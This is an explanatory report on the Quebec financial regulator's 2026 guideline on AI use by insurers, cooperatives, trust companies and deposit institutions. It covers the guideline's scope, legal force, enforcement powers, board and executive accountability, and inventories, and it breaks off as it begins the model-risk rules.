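# Quebec's guideline on the use of artificial intelligence by financial institutions

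## What the guideline is and how it came about

The Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence is a 17-page document from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF). The guideline describes how insurers, financial services cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions should manage the AI systems they use. The AMF published the final text in spring 2026, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. France's market regulator is a separate body with the same name and initials.

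### The regulator and the institutions it oversees

The AMF regulates most of Quebec's financial sector, including insurance, deposit institutions, securities and derivatives, the distribution of financial products, mortgage brokerage and credit assessment (AMF, 2024). It is the prudential regulator for insurers and deposit-takers, which means it checks whether a firm has the money and the management to keep its promises, such as paying a claim in twenty years or returning a deposit on demand. For example, in the issue of its *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026) that contains the guideline, the AMF also reminds insurers chartered in Quebec that their actuaries must report each year on the company's present and projected finances. The AMF also oversees how firms treat their customers, a job that some countries give to a separate authority.

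The guideline applies to four kinds of institution:

- Authorized insurers sell life, health, property or casualty insurance. Industrial Alliance, a life insurer with its head office in Quebec City, is one. Insurers from outside the province need the AMF's authorization too, and Travelers Canada holds it.
- Financial services cooperatives belong to their members, who bank at local branches known as caisses. Desjardins Group is the Quebec example.
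- Authorized trust companies hold and administer property for other people, for instance an estate or a pension fund. Desjardins Trust is one.
- Other authorized deposit institutions take deposits from the public without being cooperatives or trust companies. In an earlier description of the guideline's scope the AMF spoke of "savings companies". This group has no Quebec example as familiar as Desjardins, and the big banks answer to a federal regulator instead.

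The AMF wants institutions to manage the risks of AI across the whole organization and to treat clients fairly. Achieving one of these aims does not ensure the other. A pricing system that overcharges one group of policyholders may not harm the insurer's finances, at least until someone discovers the overcharging, and a trading system can lose a lot of money without treating any client unfairly. In its English summary, the AMF (2026) adds that it hopes to give institutions "the clarity needed to innovate with confidence".

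### What counts as an AI system

The AMF took its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) 2024 recommendation on AI. Under this definition, an AI system is machine-based and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Systems differ in how autonomously they work and how much they adapt once in use.

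Whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on the word "infers". A car insurer might price its policies in a spreadsheet that multiplies a base premium of $600 by 1.2 for a driver under 25 and by 0.9 for a car with a garage, which makes $648. If an actuary chose every step, the spreadsheet only does the arithmetic and does not infer how to reach the price, so it falls outside the definition. It would ordinarily still count as a model, a method that turns input data into estimates, and the AMF has a separate Model Risk Management Guideline for models.

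The answer is less certain if the actuary used software to fit the 1.2 to ten years of claims. The software then inferred from data how to generate the premium, even though the spreadsheet will not learn any further. The AMF gives no worked examples that settle this. Its 2024 discussion paper, *Meilleures pratiques pour l'utilisation responsable de l'IA dans le secteur financier*, separated AI systems from the static models long used in finance by four features: complexity (up to millions of parameters), reliance on probabilities, opacity, and, in some systems, the ability to keep changing with new data. A table of a dozen fitted factors looks more like a static model by those criteria. But they are not part of the 2026 definition, so an institution that relies on them is making its own judgment.

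A trained credit-scoring model fits the definition more easily. Developers train it on the records of past borrowers to find which combinations of income, debt and payment history tended to precede a default. The model then predicts each new applicant's probability of default, using a method the software derived from data, and the result influences whether the lender approves the loan. On the natural reading, the definition would still cover a model that is frozen after training, since systems may differ in how far they adapt. A simple scorecard with ten weights may be hardly more elaborate than the insurer's spreadsheet, but it differs in that its weights were derived from data.

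The guideline also covers a chatbot built on a large language model (a model that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce plausible language), because it generates content without anyone having written a rule for each answer. The language model is one component of the AI system, which also includes whatever the institution has built around it, such as the instructions it receives and the documents it can search. The guideline would not cover an older kind of chatbot that shows a fixed text when the customer presses a button.

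The discussion paper had used a different definition, from a federal bill that never became law. That definition named techniques, including neural networks and machine learning, and covered only data related to human activity. The OECD wording has neither limit, so it covers a system that predicts flood damage from satellite images whether or not its data relate to human activity. The AMF also makes clear that the guideline covers every use of an AI system by an institution, including uses unrelated to client files, such as summarizing internal memos.

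### How much AI institutions use, and for what

The Future Skills Centre's *Adoption de l'IA générative dans le secteur financier canadien* (2026) reports that the financial sector has long relied on AI for analysis, modelling and fraud detection. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2024), 10.9% of finance and insurance businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months. Statistics Canada put that share at 30.6% in 2025 and, in the 2026 edition of the *Analysis*, at 40.4%, compared with 19.2% of businesses in all sectors. The 2026 figures are based on 9,251 responses from a sample of 21,105 businesses, collected between April 1 and May 6.

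Text analytics and large language models were the most common applications in the sector in 2026, at 38.8% each. These figures cover businesses of every size across Canada, from three-person brokerages to national insurers, so readers can infer little from them about any one institution under the guideline. The Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Artificial intelligence in Québec businesses* reports that 12.7% of all Quebec businesses used AI in the year to the second quarter of 2025, close to the Canadian figure of 12.2% for the same period, but it gives no separate figure for finance.

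Larger institutions seem to be further along. The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey Highlights* (2026) reports the answers of 54 senior risk specialists surveyed between February 23 and March 13, 2026. Nearly all of their organizations used AI, most of them to a limited or moderate degree. They typically used it to extract data from financial documents, summarize news and research, and automate the flow of paperwork. The respondents said they used AI to finish existing tasks faster and did not let it fully automate critical decisions. Over the next two years, they planned to expand its use in investment research, back-office work, the prevention of financial crime and customer service. When asked about obstacles, 58% cited fitting AI into existing infrastructure and 56% cited a shortage of skills. The sample is small and includes respondents from banks, pension funds and fund managers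 that the guideline does not cover.

An earlier federal survey suggests that AI had already come closer to core decisions. In 2023 two federal bodies sent a voluntary questionnaire to federally regulated institutions: the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) and Canada's federal prudential regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The share of institutions using AI had risen from 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023, according to *OSFI and FCAC Report on AI Use and Risk*, an account of the results by the law firm Blakes. Baker McKenzie's *Amplified risks for financial institutions from AI* (2024) lists the more critical uses in the same federal report: pricing, underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone), claims management, trading, investment decisions and credit decisions. This need not contradict what the Bank of Canada heard, since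 a lender can use a model's score in every credit decision and still have an employee make the final decision.

Financial institutions use AI in varied ways. In October 2025, Desjardins unveiled a platform that uses machine learning on customer data to personalize insurance products, according to Insurance Business' *Canadians embrace AI for routine finances but want humans for big decisions*. TD, a federally regulated bank, has deployed an AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps with some independence, for parts of the analysis of mortgage applications. TD says the agent cuts the time needed to prepare a file from several hours to a few minutes. The TD example comes from *IA : la confiance devient l'enjeu central* (2026), a Finance et Investissement article on talks that the Montreal research institute Mila held with financial institutions, insurers, regulators and researchers.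 Several experts there also warned of "shadow AI", employees' use of generative tools that their employer has not approved, which surveys of official projects will miss.

### From a commissioned report to a guideline

The AMF took about four and a half years to get from its first report on the subject to the final text. In November 2021 it signed the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, and published a report it had commissioned from Algora Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory of the Université de Montréal and Mila. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a professor of ethics and political philosophy who had played a central part in the Declaration, led the work. His team reviewed expert literature and cases of AI use in finance, and held workshops where consumers voiced their concerns. The AMF's *L'Autorité dévoile un rapport important sur l'utilisation responsable de l'intelligence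 artificielle* (2021) describes the ten resulting recommendations, three for the regulator and seven for the industry, which were not binding.

In 2023 the AMF contributed to a province-wide reflection on AI regulation under the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, and in February 2024 it published the discussion paper with 30 best practices. The practices fall into six groups: consumer protection, transparency, the suitability of systems, responsibility, design and use, and risk management. Some closely anticipate the guideline, such as the practice that consumers should know when an AI system that presents itself as human is automated. The AMF stated in the paper that no practice created a new obligation. It addressed the paper to a much wider audience than the guideline, including brokers, advisers, investment fund managers and credit assessment agents.

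The industry had until June 14, 2024 to comment, Investment Executive reported. According to the AMF's *AI in the financial sector*, participants broadly supported the guideline's objectives and agreed that consumers needed protection. They asked for consistency with existing frameworks in Canada and abroad, principles that scale with the level of risk, and room to innovate. The AMF's favourable summary is the only record of their comments used here. The final text matches their requests in at least one respect, since it consists of principles that the AMF wants institutions to apply according to their nature, size, complexity and risk profile.

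On June 19, 2024, five days after comments closed, the AMF and Mila announced a three-year partnership. Under it, AI specialists help the regulator follow how the financial sector adopts AI, the two organizations do joint research, and the AMF has access to Mila's premises and its network of more than 1,400 researchers, students and professors. The AMF also wanted advice on using AI in its own supervision. They announced no role for Mila in writing rules, so the partnership seems to be a source of expertise rather than a step in drafting the guideline.

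The AMF had planned to publish a draft guideline for consultation by the beginning of 2025, but published it on July 3. It took comments until November 7 and then amended the draft.

Sources give different dates for the final version because it was issued in several steps within a month. On March 30, 2026, Yves Ouellet, the AMF's president and chief executive, signed the decision establishing the guideline, although the accompanying notice is dated March 26. The AMF published the decision and the full French text in its Bulletin on April 2, which is the formal date because the governing statutes require publication there. Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout (2026), in *Quebec's AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*, and the Chambre de l'assurance's *AI in Insurance* (2026) both give April 7, which is probably when the AMF announced the text more widely. The AMF's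 website dates the English version April 24, but Décary-Kostiw and colleagues still knew of only a French text on April 30, so the English file may have gone online a little later than its date suggests. All the sources give May 1, 2027 as the effective date, which leaves institutions almost thirteen months from formal publication to prepare.

### How the text is built

After its definitions, the guideline covers the duties of the board and senior management and risk management across the institution. It then covers the inventory and risk rating of AI systems, each stage of a system's life cycle, from the reason for choosing it to its monitoring, and finally the fair treatment of clients. Annex 2 gives examples of the information an institution might record about a system. Annex 1 contains four principles of trustworthy AI, which the AMF adapted from the OECD's five. It merged the OECD's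 principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being into the one on ethics, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The merged principle includes fairness and privacy, and under it a system should neither perpetuate historical biases nor contribute to financial exclusion. The AMF's description of it does not mention growth or sustainable development. Transparency and explainability mean that the institution discloses its use of a system and can explain how the system works and what it produces. Robustness, safety and security call for stable results, suitable controls and secure access. Accountability requires a person who is fully responsible for the system and has the skills and information needed for that role.

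## Who is bound and what legal force the guideline has

The guideline has legal force only through duties that already bind the institutions. Insurers in Quebec have a statutory duty to follow sound practices, and the guideline gives the AMF's opinion of what that duty involves when they use AI. Ignoring the guideline is not an offence and carries no fine, but if an insurer fails in the duty, the AMF can order it to change its practices. An insurer that disobeys the order risks a fine of up to $2 million for a first offence.

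### Four statutes and one signature

The AMF relied on four statutes because no single one covers all the institutions concerned. Each allows it to address guidelines to a particular kind of institution.

| Statute | Section | Whom the AMF may address |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers Act | 463 | All authorized insurers, one class of them, or a federation to which they belong |
| Act respecting financial services cooperatives | 565.1 | All cooperatives, one class of them, caisses, or a federation of caisses |
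| Deposit Institutions and Deposit Protection Act | 42.2 | All authorized deposit institutions, one class of them, or their federations |
| Trust Companies and Savings Companies Act | 254 | All authorized trust companies, or one class of them |

The cooperatives are essentially the credit unions that belong to Desjardins, according to the law firm Lavery.

Only the AMF's president and chief executive can establish a guideline. For this guideline, the AMF's superintendent of financial institutions (an official with no connection to the federal regulator, OSFI) recommended a text that the staff had prepared. The AMF then had to publish the guideline in its Bulletin and send a copy to Quebec's Minister of Finance, whose approval is not required. The AMF held a public consultation, although section 463 does not itself require one.

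The AMF could have proposed binding rules on AI for insurers, since section 485 of the *Insurers Act* (Québec Official Publisher, 2018) allows it to set standards for their commercial and management practices by regulation. Making a regulation takes more steps than issuing a guideline. The AMF would have had to publish a draft, wait at least 30 days and get the approval of the minister, who may amend the text. A regulation can also carry its own penalties. Under section 464, the AMF uses a guideline only to inform institutions of measures that, in its opinion, "they may establish to satisfy their obligations". A guideline must also be general and impersonal, so it cannot single out a company.

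### What the AMF can do when an institution ignores the guideline

An authorized insurer must follow sound commercial practices, which include treating clients fairly, and sound and prudent management practices, which include good governance. It must also be able to show the AMF that it does both. This pressures the insurer to keep evidence, because an absence of complaints does not show that it manages its systems soundly.

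If an insurer used a dozen AI systems to price policies and sort claims but didn't keep the central inventory of them that the AMF expects, the AMF would probably begin by asking questions. It can require the insurer, its actuary, its auditor or another company in its financial group to provide any document or information it considers useful for applying the Insurers Act. An insurer that refuses faces an administrative penalty of $1,000, which the AMF can impose without going to court. Knowingly giving false information is an offence, with a fine of $15,000 to $150,000 for a company.

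The AMF could next send the insurer written instructions. Unlike a guideline, they concern one company and set out what the AMF believes that company's obligations are. The AMF must let the insurer comment before it sends the instructions, and it need not publish them. The Act has no specific penalty for ignoring instructions. It does have one for failing to comply with "an order or other decision" of the AMF, but it is unclear whether instructions count as a decision.

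An order has more force. If the AMF believes that the insurer is failing to perform its obligations "in full, properly and without delay", it may order the insurer to stop doing something or to take specified measures, such as drawing up the inventory. It must give reasons and at least 15 days' notice, though a provisional order, which lasts up to 15 days, needs no notice. The AMF can also order an insurer to stop selling certain contracts without a human representative, which would shut down an automated sales channel. It can issue an order to an outside company that carries on the insurer's activities. That would include a contractor that settles claims with its own AI system, but might not include a supplier that only licenses software to the insurer.

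An insurer that disobeys an order faces an administrative penalty of $10,000 a day. The AMF can instead prosecute, and a company then faces a fine of $30,000 to $2 million, which doubles for a second offence and triples after that. The law presumes that the directors also committed the offence unless they establish that they exercised due diligence. An individual faces up to 18 months in prison.

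The AMF may also suspend or revoke the authorization that every insurer needs to do business, if the insurer is failing in its obligations and the AMF considers the measure to be in the public interest. On the same grounds, it may instead attach conditions to the authorization so that the insurer can correct the failure. For example, it might let an insurer keep selling car insurance on condition that an employee reviews every refusal. The AMF may also ask the Superior Court for an injunction.

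The direct sanctions are the penalties for withholding information or disobeying an order and the limits on an authorization. None of them is a punishment for departing from the guideline as such. The Act sets fixed penalties for many failures, such as $2,500 for an insurer that has no policy on complaints, but not for ignoring a guideline or for unsound practice in general. Questions and written instructions put indirect pressure on an insurer, mainly because it knows that an order may follow. The guideline might also count against an insurer in court, since a judge who sets a fine may treat a failure to follow "recommendations or warnings" as an aggravating factor, though it is debatable whether a guideline is a recommendation in that sense.

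These powers and amounts apply to insurers, as the law stood in December 2024. Those for cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions are set out in their own statutes. Quebec's privacy law, which applies to some of the same uses of AI, has separate penalties.

### "Expects", "should" and "could"

The wording of the guideline fits its legal status. The AMF "expects" certain results, for instance that an institution manage its AI systems according to a risk-based classification. Most of the detailed provisions use *devrait* ("should"), and a smaller number of suggestions use *pourrait* ("could"). For example, an institution should give each system a risk rating, and it could give a cautious provisional rating to any system not yet rated. The French text never uses *doit* ("must") for what an institution is to do.

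"Could" leaves institutions a choice, but "should" is harder to interpret, partly because the AMF describes its guidelines in two ways. On its page for *Insurers*, it calls them measures that "may be taken" to satisfy legal obligations. In its summary of this guideline, the AMF (2026) reminds institutions that they are "responsible for adopting and appropriately implementing" the expectations, which sounds much less optional. The statute supports the softer reading, and an insurer may satisfy its duty by other means. But the AMF also has a supervisory framework for assessing whether institutions meet each guideline's expectations. An institution that does not follow a "should" expectation would be wise to record what it does instead and why that works as well.

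### Proportionality: a small mutual and Desjardins

Proportionality lets a small institution meet the same expectations with simpler means. For example, a mutual insurer (one that its policyholders own) might have 40 employees and sell home and farm insurance in one region. It might use a chatbot and a tool that flags suspicious claims, both from outside suppliers. Its inventory of AI systems might fit on a page. Its head of finance could also be the senior manager accountable for AI, since the AMF lets that manager hold other roles as long as they do not compromise the independence it expects. If the mutual belongs to a federation, the federation may supply common policies. Under the AMF's *Guidelines Insurers*, these policies should be consistent with the members' own legal obligations.

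Desjardins would need more than this. In *Consultation réglementaire* (2026), a letter to the AMF about advisers' certificates, Mouvement Desjardins reports more than $524 billion in assets and more than 10 million members and clients. It offers wealth management, life insurance and property insurance across Canada through its own employees and independent distributors. If several of these businesses used the same fraud model, their managers would need a common method for rating it. A single executive accountable for all the systems would need specialized staff and regular reports.

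The AMF sets no minimum level of assets or number of employees for an expectation to apply, and an institution's risk profile can matter more than its size. If the small mutual let its tool reject claims without review, it would need stricter controls on that tool than Desjardins needs on a program that summarizes internal memos. Without thresholds, small institutions also have to judge for themselves how much control is enough, often with no lawyer or data scientist on staff.

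### Where the scope ends

Insurers from outside Quebec also need the AMF's authorization, so a company with a federal or Ontario charter that sells home insurance in Quebec has to satisfy both the AMF and its home regulator. The AMF does not explain in the guideline whether it expects such a company to apply the guideline to AI systems used only in other provinces. A company from outside Quebec that only reinsures other insurers in the province needs no authorization, so the guideline does not apply to it.

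The guideline also does not apply to the insurance funds that some professional orders run to cover their members' liability, or to reciprocal unions, whose members pool money to insure one another. The AMF requires these insurers to follow only the guidelines it specifically intends for them, and it does not name them in this one.

The AMF's guideline doesn't cover federally chartered banks, since they answer to OSFI, which has its own guideline. But an insurance company owned by a bank is a separate legal person, and if it sells insurance in Quebec, it needs the AMF's authorization and comes under the AMF's guideline. One banking group may therefore have to follow both guidelines.

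The AMF did not address the guideline to securities dealers, securities advisers or investment fund managers, although it regulates them and they are "authorized financial institutions" under the Insurers Act. Canada's securities regulators have issued a separate notice on AI for the securities industry.

### Brokers and advisers

Brokerage firms and individual advisers are also outside the guideline's scope, but it will affect them indirectly. On August 20, 2026, the Chambre de l'assurance, whose members include brokers, agents, claims adjusters and financial planners, told members that the guideline does not target them as individuals. But the Chambre expects insurers to revise the tools they provide, the decisions they pass on and their internal policies. An insurer might, for example, limit how advisers use its quoting tool or ask them to record each AI recommendation they follow. The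 Chambre advised members to ask their employers and partner insurers which AI systems they use and how they plan to prepare for May 2027. It also wants members to be able to explain, for example, why a model recommended different premiums for different clients.

Insurers have a legal reason to pass the guideline's expectations on to firms that work for them. An insurer that entrusts part of its activity to someone else keeps all its obligations under the Insurers Act. If a brokerage uses an AI system to carry out a task for an insurer and treats clients unfairly, the AMF can hold the insurer to account. The insurer can protect itself by writing conditions into its contract with the brokerage, and those conditions may bind the brokerage more strongly than the guideline binds the insurer.

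The Chambre de l'assurance went further than the AMF on two points. It wrote that the guideline applies to insurance firms as well as financial institutions, and that each firm must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. But the AMF's list of addressees does not include firms, so a brokerage is bound only if it is also an authorized insurer. The Chambre also wrote that the AMF now requires human oversight or authorization of decisions that an AI system influences. The guideline mentions human review of results only as an example of a constraint for high-risk systems about which the institution lacks information.

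Advisers also have their own professional duties, which apply regardless of the guideline. In its guide *Vos obligations professionnelles et déontologiques à l'ère de l'IA*, the Chambre de l'assurance derives duties of competence (including with technology), confidentiality and honesty from existing law and codes of ethics. An adviser who pastes a client's finances into a public chatbot may therefore breach the duty of confidentiality even before the guideline takes effect in May 2027. The Chambre de la sécurité financière, a self-regulatory body for advisers, told Insurance Portal (2026) that there had been no disciplinary decisions related to the use of AI.

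### Principles or fixed rules

The AMF prefers principles to "the enactment of specific rules" in all its prudential work, and wants its guidelines to be flexible enough for institutions to design their own procedures. The Quebec law professors Mignault and Rousseau (2025) argue in *L'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle en finance* that this approach especially suits AI, because detailed rules are clear but work poorly in a complex field that changes fast. For instance, a 2022 rule about how to test a credit-scoring model might have been little help to an institution that wanted to deploy a chatbot two years later. They add that supervision depends on trust between the regulator and the institutions, with coercion as a last resort; an institution that expects a fine for every gap has a reason to hide its gaps.

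The same flexibility can make the guideline weak. An institution that doubts the AMF will ever issue an order has little to lose by delaying compliance. Revoking an authorization, the strongest sanction, is the least credible one against the largest institutions, because doing so over a poor inventory would hurt millions of clients. The AMF need not publish its instructions, so clients and competitors may never learn that it found a problem.

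An institution willing to comply might still complain of uncertainty, because it cannot know in advance whether its controls will satisfy a supervisor, and two supervisors might disagree. Mignault and Rousseau accept that rules are more predictable to apply and give clearer guidance in private lawsuits. A client who believes an AI system treated her unfairly would find it easier to point to a broken rule than to argue about sound practice.

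The argument for principles is strongest for technical work such as validation, where good methods change from year to year and differ between systems. It is weaker for simple expectations, such as telling clients when they are dealing with an AI system. A fixed rule on this would not go out of date quickly, and a small insurer could follow it as easily as Desjardins. The AMF could still turn such expectations into a regulation, with penalties, if the minister approved.

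## Who answers for AI inside an institution

The AMF expects particular people inside each institution to answer for AI. The board of directors oversees the use of AI, one senior executive is accountable for all the AI systems, and model owners are responsible for individual systems. These expectations add to the general duties in the AMF's Governance Guideline. As the AMF (2021) notes there, Quebec's statutes already make the board responsible for ensuring that the institution follows sound practices. Naming an executive for AI does not relieve the directors of that responsibility.

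### What the board has to do

The board should ensure that senior management promotes a culture of responsible AI use. The AMF does not explain how, but pay is one place to start, since the Governance Guideline already asks institutions to avoid pay that encourages excessive risk-taking. If a claims manager's bonus depends on how many files the software closes without an adjuster, the manager has a reason to overlook signs that it closes some wrongly.

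Directors should also hear regularly about "evolving trends, risks and material changes" that could alter the institution's risk profile. *AI in the Boardroom E2*, a bulletin for company directors from the law firm Fasken, quotes this phrase from the official English version. The AMF does not define "regularly" or ask the board to approve each system. Under the Governance Guideline, senior management must give the board information that is complete, understandable and relevant enough for informed decisions. A list of 140 system names would hardly meet that standard. A page on the five systems that affect the most clients, including what has changed since the last meeting, would come closer.

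The third expectation is that board members collectively know enough to understand the institution's AI risks, particularly when AI carries out critical activities. Some directors can therefore know little about AI, as long as others can make up for it. The AMF does not define critical activities in the guideline. For a home insurer, they would probably include deciding claims but not summarizing internal memos.

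Fasken suggests that the expertise can come from directors or outside advisers. An adviser can help, but the AMF refers to the competence of the board's members, so directors who could not question what their adviser told them would probably not meet its expectations.

The law firm Fasken thinks the guideline may help show whether the directors of any large Canadian company have met their duty of care, the legal duty to act as a reasonably careful person would. Directors of insurers have a more definite reason to keep records of what they asked and learned, because they may have to show due diligence if the company commits an offence.

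### The accountable executive and the model owners

Senior management should set up the governance needed to control AI risks and keep its knowledge of the systems adequate as the technology changes and employees come and go. It should also make sure that validation, which tests whether a system is fit for its purpose, happens at a frequency that suits the technology. A model that keeps adjusting to new data may need more frequent tests than one that stays fixed.

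One member of senior management should be accountable for all of the institution's AI systems. Model owners should be in charge of the systems throughout their life cycle and keep that executive informed. The role of model owner comes from the AMF's *Model Risk Management Guideline*. An owner may be a person or a team, according to the law firm BLG's summary, *Québec’s AMF lays out its expectations for the use of AI*.

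Fasken describes the owners as people "reporting to" the executive, which could suggest that the executive is their boss. The French text says only that they should keep the executive informed. The owner of a claims model can therefore work in the claims department and take instructions from its head. This keeps the owner close to the people who use the model, but the owner may then have to report a problem that the department head would rather handle quietly.

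Responsibility is less clear when a system contains several models. A claims system might use one model to assess photographs of the damage, another to estimate the repair cost and a third to flag possible fraud, each with its own owner. If each model works as intended but together they wrongly refuse claims, each owner could reasonably say the fault lies elsewhere. In its principles of trustworthy AI, the AMF wants one person to be fully responsible for a system, so an institution would do well to choose a lead owner for each one.

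The AMF also expects different knowledge from different groups of employees:

| Group | What they should know |
|---|---|
| People who write policies and procedures | AI systems and their risks, the institution's risk appetite and its ethical positions |
| People who apply those policies | AI systems and their risks |
| Developers and buyers | The business need, how the systems work, their risks and how to reduce them |
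| Users and the heads of their business lines | What the systems cannot do well, and the limits the institution has placed on their use |

The AMF does not prescribe a course or a test for any of them. The expectation may be hardest for buyers to meet, because they need to know how a system works even if its supplier discloses little. Users need to know less. An adjuster does not need to know how a model calculates a score, but should know, for example, that its developers trained it only on home claims and that it may score a shop's claim inaccurately.

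### How a problem reaches the board

Suppose a home insurer receives 200 water-damage claims a week and uses a model to recommend which ones to refuse. The model normally recommends refusing 6% of them. After a software update, it recommends refusing 15%, and many of the additional refusals are for valid claims from older apartment buildings. The adjusters usually follow the recommendations, so the insurer refuses about 18 more claims a week.

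The AMF's expectations cover parts of what should happen next, and the insurer has to design the rest.

| Step | What the AMF expects | What the insurer must design |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Monitoring of the system's performance and use, and users who know its limits | The refusal rate that sets off an alert, and a way for adjusters to report doubts |
| The model owner looks into it | An owner in charge of the system throughout its life cycle | A deadline, and access to the data and the supplier |
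| The accountable executive finds out | An owner who keeps the executive informed | Which problems to report, and how quickly |
| Someone restricts or stops the model | Controls that match the system's risk rating | Who can suspend the model, and how claims proceed without it |
| The board hears about it | Regular information on important changes that could alter the risk profile | What counts as important, and who tells the board between meetings |

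A single adjuster might see only two or three odd refusals a week and find a plausible reason for each. An automated alert would be better at spotting the change in the overall rate. The AMF mentions such alerts only in its examples of information to record about a system, so an insurer could decide not to have them and might then learn of the problem from complaints. If the owner also waited two weeks for the supplier to reply before telling the executive, about 36 more clients would receive refusals.

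The model owner may want to switch the model off, while the head of claims may object that there aren't enough adjusters to assess 200 files a week by hand. The AMF does not specify who decides. As a compromise, an adjuster could review every recommended refusal until the supplier has fixed the fault. The insurer would also have to decide whether to reopen the earlier refusals, in keeping with its duty to treat clients fairly. If a discriminatory factor caused the fault, the AMF says that the insurer should correct the system without delay and that a report should go to the relevant bodies according to the severity of the problem.

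How soon the board hears about the fault depends on the fault's scale. If the insurer corrected it in three days and paid the affected clients, a line in the board's next regular update would probably be enough. If it had lasted for six months, more than 400 clients would have received an additional refusal, and the directors would need to know immediately.

The AMF also expects a periodic assessment of the institution's overall AI risk. It gives examples of who should receive the results: the people in charge of the systems, the managers of teams that use or validate them, and senior management. The examples do not include the board, so the directors might hear about the claims model only from the executive accountable for it and would be wise to have another source. Under the Governance Guideline, the risk management and compliance functions should have direct access to the board, and the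 board's audit committee should meet the head of internal audit without senior management at least once a year. iA Financial Group, which includes Industrial Alliance, reports that its audit committee held such a private meeting after every regular meeting in 2025.

### Can one executive answer for everything?

Without an accountable executive, the claims, underwriting and human resources departments could each buy AI systems and judge the risks by their own standards. The institution might be unable to tell the AMF how many systems it uses. One executive can require a common method and settle disputes between a department that wants a system and people who doubt it is ready. The AMF and the board also know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

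But the AMF does not list the powers that go with the position. An executive who cannot suspend the claims model over the objections of the head of claims would be accountable for a decision that someone else made. In a large group, the executive also cannot follow every model personally and depends on what the models' owners choose to report. Department heads might pay less attention to their own systems because a colleague is accountable for them.

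The AMF recommends a "three lines of defense" model in its Governance Guideline. The units that run the business manage its risks day to day. Finance, risk management, compliance and, at insurers, the actuaries oversee those units and should be independent of operations. Internal audit is independent of both groups and assesses the whole arrangement. The AMF removed the passages about risk management and internal audit from the draft guideline on AI, as BLG points out, but the Governance Guideline still applies. Neither guideline places the accountable executive for AI in any of these groups.

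The executive may hold other positions, subject to the expectations of independence for each. The AMF's footnote on this does not name any forbidden combination, but some are much harder to defend than others:

- A head of claims knows what the systems do in practice but benefits from the savings they bring. The people who validate them should therefore answer to someone else.
- A head of technology understands the systems better than most executives, but may have built or bought many of them. The same separation is needed.
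- A chief risk officer is used to challenging other departments. If that officer also decided which systems to use, the risk management team would have to check its own boss's decisions. Leaving those decisions to the departments would avoid this, but the officer would then be accountable for the rules more than for the systems.
- A head of internal audit could hardly take on the role at all, since auditors would have to assess systems for which their own head is accountable.

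A small insurer has fewer people to choose from to answer for AI. A mutual with 40 employees might pick its head of finance, although the AMF counts finance among the functions that should be independent of operations. The Governance Guideline leaves room for this because it allows some institutions to ensure independence through "a mere segregation of duties". For example, the claims manager could run the AI tool, the head of finance could answer for it, and an outside actuary could test it.

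In a large institution, the best person to answer for AI is probably an executive from the operating side with the authority to suspend any system, while validators answer to the chief risk officer. The executive could act quickly, and the validators could tell the board if the executive did not.

### What institutions have in place

iA has published a fairly detailed description of how it governs AI. It has had a corporate policy on AI risk since 2024, and a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Committee examines the ethical implications of high-impact uses. This committee supports the Executive Risk Management Committee, which consists of members of senior management. The chief risk officer is accountable to the board. In 2025 iA also drew up an inventory of its AI systems and their uses.

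In that description, iA does not identify one executive as accountable for all its AI systems. It assigns AI risk to the committee on responsible AI, model risk to the Financial Risk Committee, and data risk to the Information Technology Risk Committee. A faulty claims model trained on poor data could concern all three. The committees can bring different expertise, but someone has to decide which one acts first, and an accountable executive could do that.

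The directors' own preparation is harder to judge. In its 2025 highlights, iA Financial Group mentions stronger governance of responsible AI and training for directors on climate and regulatory issues, but it does not say whether the training covered AI.

Desjardins Group's *2025 Social and Cooperative Responsibility Report* (2026) describes a similar separation of duties for security. The Security Office manages the risks, the risk management division oversees that office, and the Monitoring Office provides an independent assessment. A chief data officer is responsible for data risks. Mandatory employee training in 2025 covered secure use of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. This training fits the AMF's expectation that users know the limits on a system's use. In the report's sections on security and personal information, Desjardins does not name an executive accountable for AI as a whole.

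The chief information security officer at Desjardins could serve as a model for an executive responsible for AI. The board appoints the officer, who is independent of the activities he or she oversees and can go directly to the board, the chief executive or the regulators when necessary. The officer oversees the cybersecurity strategy and receives quarterly reports from the Security Office. An AI executive with similar access would not have to rely on department heads to pass on bad news.

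Other companies' public statements may be much more general. Sun Life's *Responsible AI* calls the insurer's approach "both an ethical and strategic imperative", which expresses an intention but does not help a client find out who answers for a particular system.

The reports from iA and Desjardins cover 2025, when institutions had seen only the draft of the guideline. They show that both groups already had some of the necessary structures, but not how either has responded to the final text. Much of the other preparation on record is advice, such as the notice the Chambre de l'assurance sent its members in August 2026. BLG has published a checklist that begins with an inventory of all AI systems, including those still in development. It then advises institutions to designate the accountable executive and the model owners, and to find out what training the board and senior management need.

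## The inventory and the risk rating

An executive who answers for all of an institution's AI systems needs to know which systems the institution uses and which could do the most harm. The AMF therefore expects the institution to count its systems, enter the more significant ones in a central inventory and give every system a risk rating. Much of this extends a method the AMF had already set out for models in general.

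### The rules for models

AI systems "rely primarily on models", according to the AMF's *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so an institution that uses AI has to follow both this guideline and the Model Risk Management Guideline.

The AMF's model guideline, published in June 2025, covers every stage of a model's use, from the reason for building it to its withdrawal. The AMF had released a consultation version on December 19, 2024, and later extended the deadline for comments from February 14 to March 7 (*Avis de prolongation de la période de consultation*, 2025). The details below come from the consultation version, and the final text may differ in places.

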